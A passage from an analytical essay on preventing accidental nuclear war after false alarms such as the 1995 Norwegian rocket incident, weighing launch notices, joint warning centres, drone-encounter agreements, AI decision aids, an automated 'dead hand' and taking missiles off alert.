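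International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. But its main purpose is to limit suffering in war, especially among civilians, not to prevent wars. If two fleets of drones destroyed each other over an empty sea because of a faulty sensor, they might kill no civilians and still bring their governments close to war. The limits the Red Cross wants on the area and duration of these weapons' use could help by keeping armed drones away from a rival's forces. Requiring a person to verify each target would also help if that person had enough time. The Patriot crew that mistakenly shot down a British Tornado had about a minute to decide.

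Some major powers have also stayed out of weaker agreements. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI early in 2026. The United States has its own voluntary declaration from the Biden years. The Irregular Warfare Center says the Trump administration has not withdrawn it but seems to pay it little attention.

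### Notices that might have helped in 1995

The 1988 launch-notification agreement shows what an effective notice might look like, although it did not apply to the Norwegian rocket. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' warning of long-range missile launches, including the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. Special centres in the two capitals exchange these messages directly, rather than by embassy post. Each notice is valid for four days, so under the same rule Norway would have had to send about seven to cover its 27-day launch window, and an officer would have received a reminder shortly before the launch.

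In 2002 a group of states adopted the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement under which members announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. Russia, Norway and the United States belong to it, but China does not. The code does not mention research rockets that do not reach orbit, although members can
announce them anyway.

In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work side by side and exchange information from their warning systems, including the area a missile came from, its direction and its predicted point of impact. Officers from both countries had already worked together at a temporary centre in Colorado over the New Year of 2000, in case computer faults caused false alarms. The permanent centre never opened. The two governments argued about taxes and who would pay for any damage,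 and their relations later deteriorated.

Such a centre would probably have been the most useful of these measures in January 1995. Russia's satellites were not watching the Norwegian Sea. American satellites had detected Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 and would probably have detected the Black Brant's much larger plume. An American officer in Moscow could have told his Russian colleague within minutes that the rocket had come from a research range on land.

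The Russian would also have had to believe him. The crew feared an attack by an American submarine, and an American planning one would have had good reason to call it a science experiment. Information from a rival is therefore less convincing than data from one's own satellite, but it can still be useful. Suppose every research launch came with a notice, and one attacker in ten would send a false one. A notice that matched the rocket would then cut the odds of an attack to a tenth of what they were. Sending a false notice would also be risky for an attacker, because it would draw attention to the launch.

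A simpler measure might have worked almost as well. Norway's letter contained what the radar crew needed to know, but it never reached them. A rule requiring such notices to appear on the crew's screens, with an acknowledgement sent back to Norway, would have addressed that failure without new sensors.

### Rules for encounters between machines

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. They modeled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which the American and Soviet navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, agreed on signals, and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. The agreement was easier to reach because it didn't require either country to reduce its fleet.

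A similar agreement for drones might set minimum distances and require a drone to signal before it approaches another country's forces. This would deal with part of the "flash war" problem. If each side knows how the other's drones normally behave, its engineers can program their own drones to allow for that, and its officers may recognise a malfunction more easily.

The comparison with 1972 has limits. A captain who receives a warning signal can use judgement, while software has to recognise the signal and respond as its programmers intended. A state might also ignore the rules during a crisis or exploit them, for instance by flying its drones just outside the agreed distance. But even an agreement that works only in peacetime would leave officers with fewer strange encounters to interpret, provided they do not rely on it once fighting is likely.

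In September 2026, after a meeting between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. A quick explanation could keep a mistaken shot from escalating, but the right people may not be on the line or willing to talk. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The channel will also be of little use if it handles cyberattacks or failures at AI companies but does not reach the officers who control armed drones.

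Neither measure would have made much difference in 1995, because the Norwegian rocket was not an autonomous weapon and China was not involved. A direct telephone line between Russia's warning centre and Andøya might have resolved the alarm in one call if someone had answered within the first few minutes.

### The case for AI in nuclear warning

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green warn about automation bias and uncrewed nuclear weapons, but also argue that AI could make nuclear forces safer. They expect that careful use of automation could make equipment more reliable, reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. The false missile counts of June 1980 give this view some support, because a program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with its sensor data would have caught them. Engineers later installed such a program.

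New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* makes a related case for software that advises a president. A president with only a few minutes cannot consider many alternatives, and existing plans may not suit the situation. Software might quickly estimate the military effects and civilian deaths of a more limited response. According to the essay, the result could still be worse than what experienced advisers would produce given hours or days, but a president who has received a missile warning does not have that much time.

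Kimball objects that a menu of options generated by software may leave out creative ones, such as waiting or calling the other government. Stressed leaders are also prone to automation bias. The objection is strong against software that ranks nuclear options but weaker against software that checks sensors for faults. Engineers can test a fault-checking program on thousands of harmless launches and known errors, but they cannot test advice on nuclear war this way.

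Whether faster software gives leaders more time also depends on how governments use the minutes it saves. A machine that assesses a warning in one minute instead of five could give the president four more minutes to think, but he may gain no time if the military responds by planning for shorter attacks or asking for a decision sooner.

### An American "dead hand"

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, want to go much further. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, a 2019 article for the website War on the Rocks, they argued that faster and stealthier missiles could soon leave a president too little time to respond. They proposed an automated system that would detect an attack and direct a response that leaders had chosen in advance. They repeated the argument in 2024.

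The best argument for an automatic retaliation system is that an enemy could no longer hope to win by killing the president and cutting communications. American submarines at sea would probably survive a surprise attack, but they normally fire only when someone with the authority orders them to, and such an attack might prevent that order. Leaders would also choose the response beforehand, when they could think calmly and consult advisers, instead of in a few minutes after being woken at night.

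A carefully designed automatic system would not have fired in most of the false alarms described here. If it required both satellites and radars to detect hundreds of missiles, it would not have responded to the faulty chip of 1980, the sunlight of 1983 or the single rocket of 1995. Opponents therefore cannot assume that every past false alarm would have ended in war. They worry about errors that nobody has foreseen. In most of the known cases, people recognised the error because they could ask questions that the designers had not thought of.

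Small risks also add up. An automatic system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake in any year would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing so over 50 years. Such a system would reduce the risk of nuclear war only if it prevented more deliberate attacks than it caused accidental ones. For that to happen, an enemy would have to be fairly likely to attack without the system, and only automation could deter it. There is little evidence for either condition, since several American submarines are normally at sea and the United States has long planned for the death of its president.

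Tougher communications and more mobile command posts would meet much the same need without removing people. So would a system like Perimeter, which was meant to wait for nuclear explosions before passing authority to surviving officers. But a system that waits cannot save missiles in their silos, and Lowther and McGiffin's concern about shrinking attack times suggests that they want one that acts sooner. Such a system would recreate the main danger of launching on warning, and no person would be there to question the warning.

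### Automation as a threat

Lowther and McGiffin see automation as a defence, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that a government could also use it for blackmail. Nuclear threats are hard to believe when both sides can retaliate, because carrying one out would be suicidal. The strong norm against using nuclear weapons also makes such threats less believable. Handing the decision to a machine appears to solve the problem of suicidal threats, since the machine would carry out the threat automatically. Game theorists compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel where the other driver can see it.

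In a survey, British members of Parliament and members of the public read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening a nuclear attack on NATO countries, such as the United Kingdom, that came to Estonia's aid. When Russia's threat was automated, participants found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

Including MPs makes the result more useful than a survey of citizens alone, since some MPs may one day advise on such a crisis. But answering a questionnaire is very different from abandoning an ally, and a real government would consult generals and intelligence services first. It might also doubt the threat, since a Russian leader could announce an automatic system while secretly keeping an off switch, and British officials would have no obvious way to check. Survey participants did not have to judge whether the system was real.

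The experiment suggests why a leader might break a promise of human control, even one he would normally want to keep. The more convincingly a leader gives up the power to stop a launch, the more effective the threat and the more dangerous a false alarm. Opponents of an American dead hand can also argue that building one would make it harder for the United States to condemn a Russian system.

### Taking missiles off alert

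In 1997, Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel proposed making missiles slower to launch. Crews could lock open the switches that ignite a missile's motors, or store warheads away from their missiles, so that a launch would take hours or days to prepare. A false alarm lasting half an hour would then end before a frightened leader could launch.

In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar steps. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other, but this was mostly symbolic. The agreement was in force when the Norwegian rocket flew, and it gave Russian leaders no extra time because crews can restore the targets very quickly.

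The strongest objection to taking missiles off alert is that it could make a crisis more dangerous. One side may start to make its missiles ready again as a precaution. The other sees this and rushes to do the same, and whichever finishes first may be tempted to attack before the other is ready. In 2010, the Obama administration gave this reason for keeping American missiles on alert. Verification is also difficult, because inspectors can count warheads in a storage site more easily than they can monitor every switch.

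Supporters can answer that a race to get ready is dangerous mainly if the slower side would lose its ability to retaliate. If each country keeps some submarines hidden at sea, neither gains much by winning the race. This argument fits the United States better than it fit Russia in the mid-1990s, when few Russian submarines were at sea. Russia would therefore have needed to make more of its forces survivable before it could safely take the rest off alert.

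Another possibility is to leave the missiles ready but stop planning to fire them within minutes. Kimball, like Dvorkin before him, wants the nuclear powers to move away from prompt retaliation. Neither side could verify that the other had changed its plans, and a frightened leader could reverse the change. But either country could make it alone, and because the missiles would stay ready, there would be no race to restore them in a crisis. If Podvig is right about Russian procedure, Russia was already prepared in 1995 to wait for proof of an attack before launching, and its missiles on alert that morning were less dangerous than their readiness suggested.
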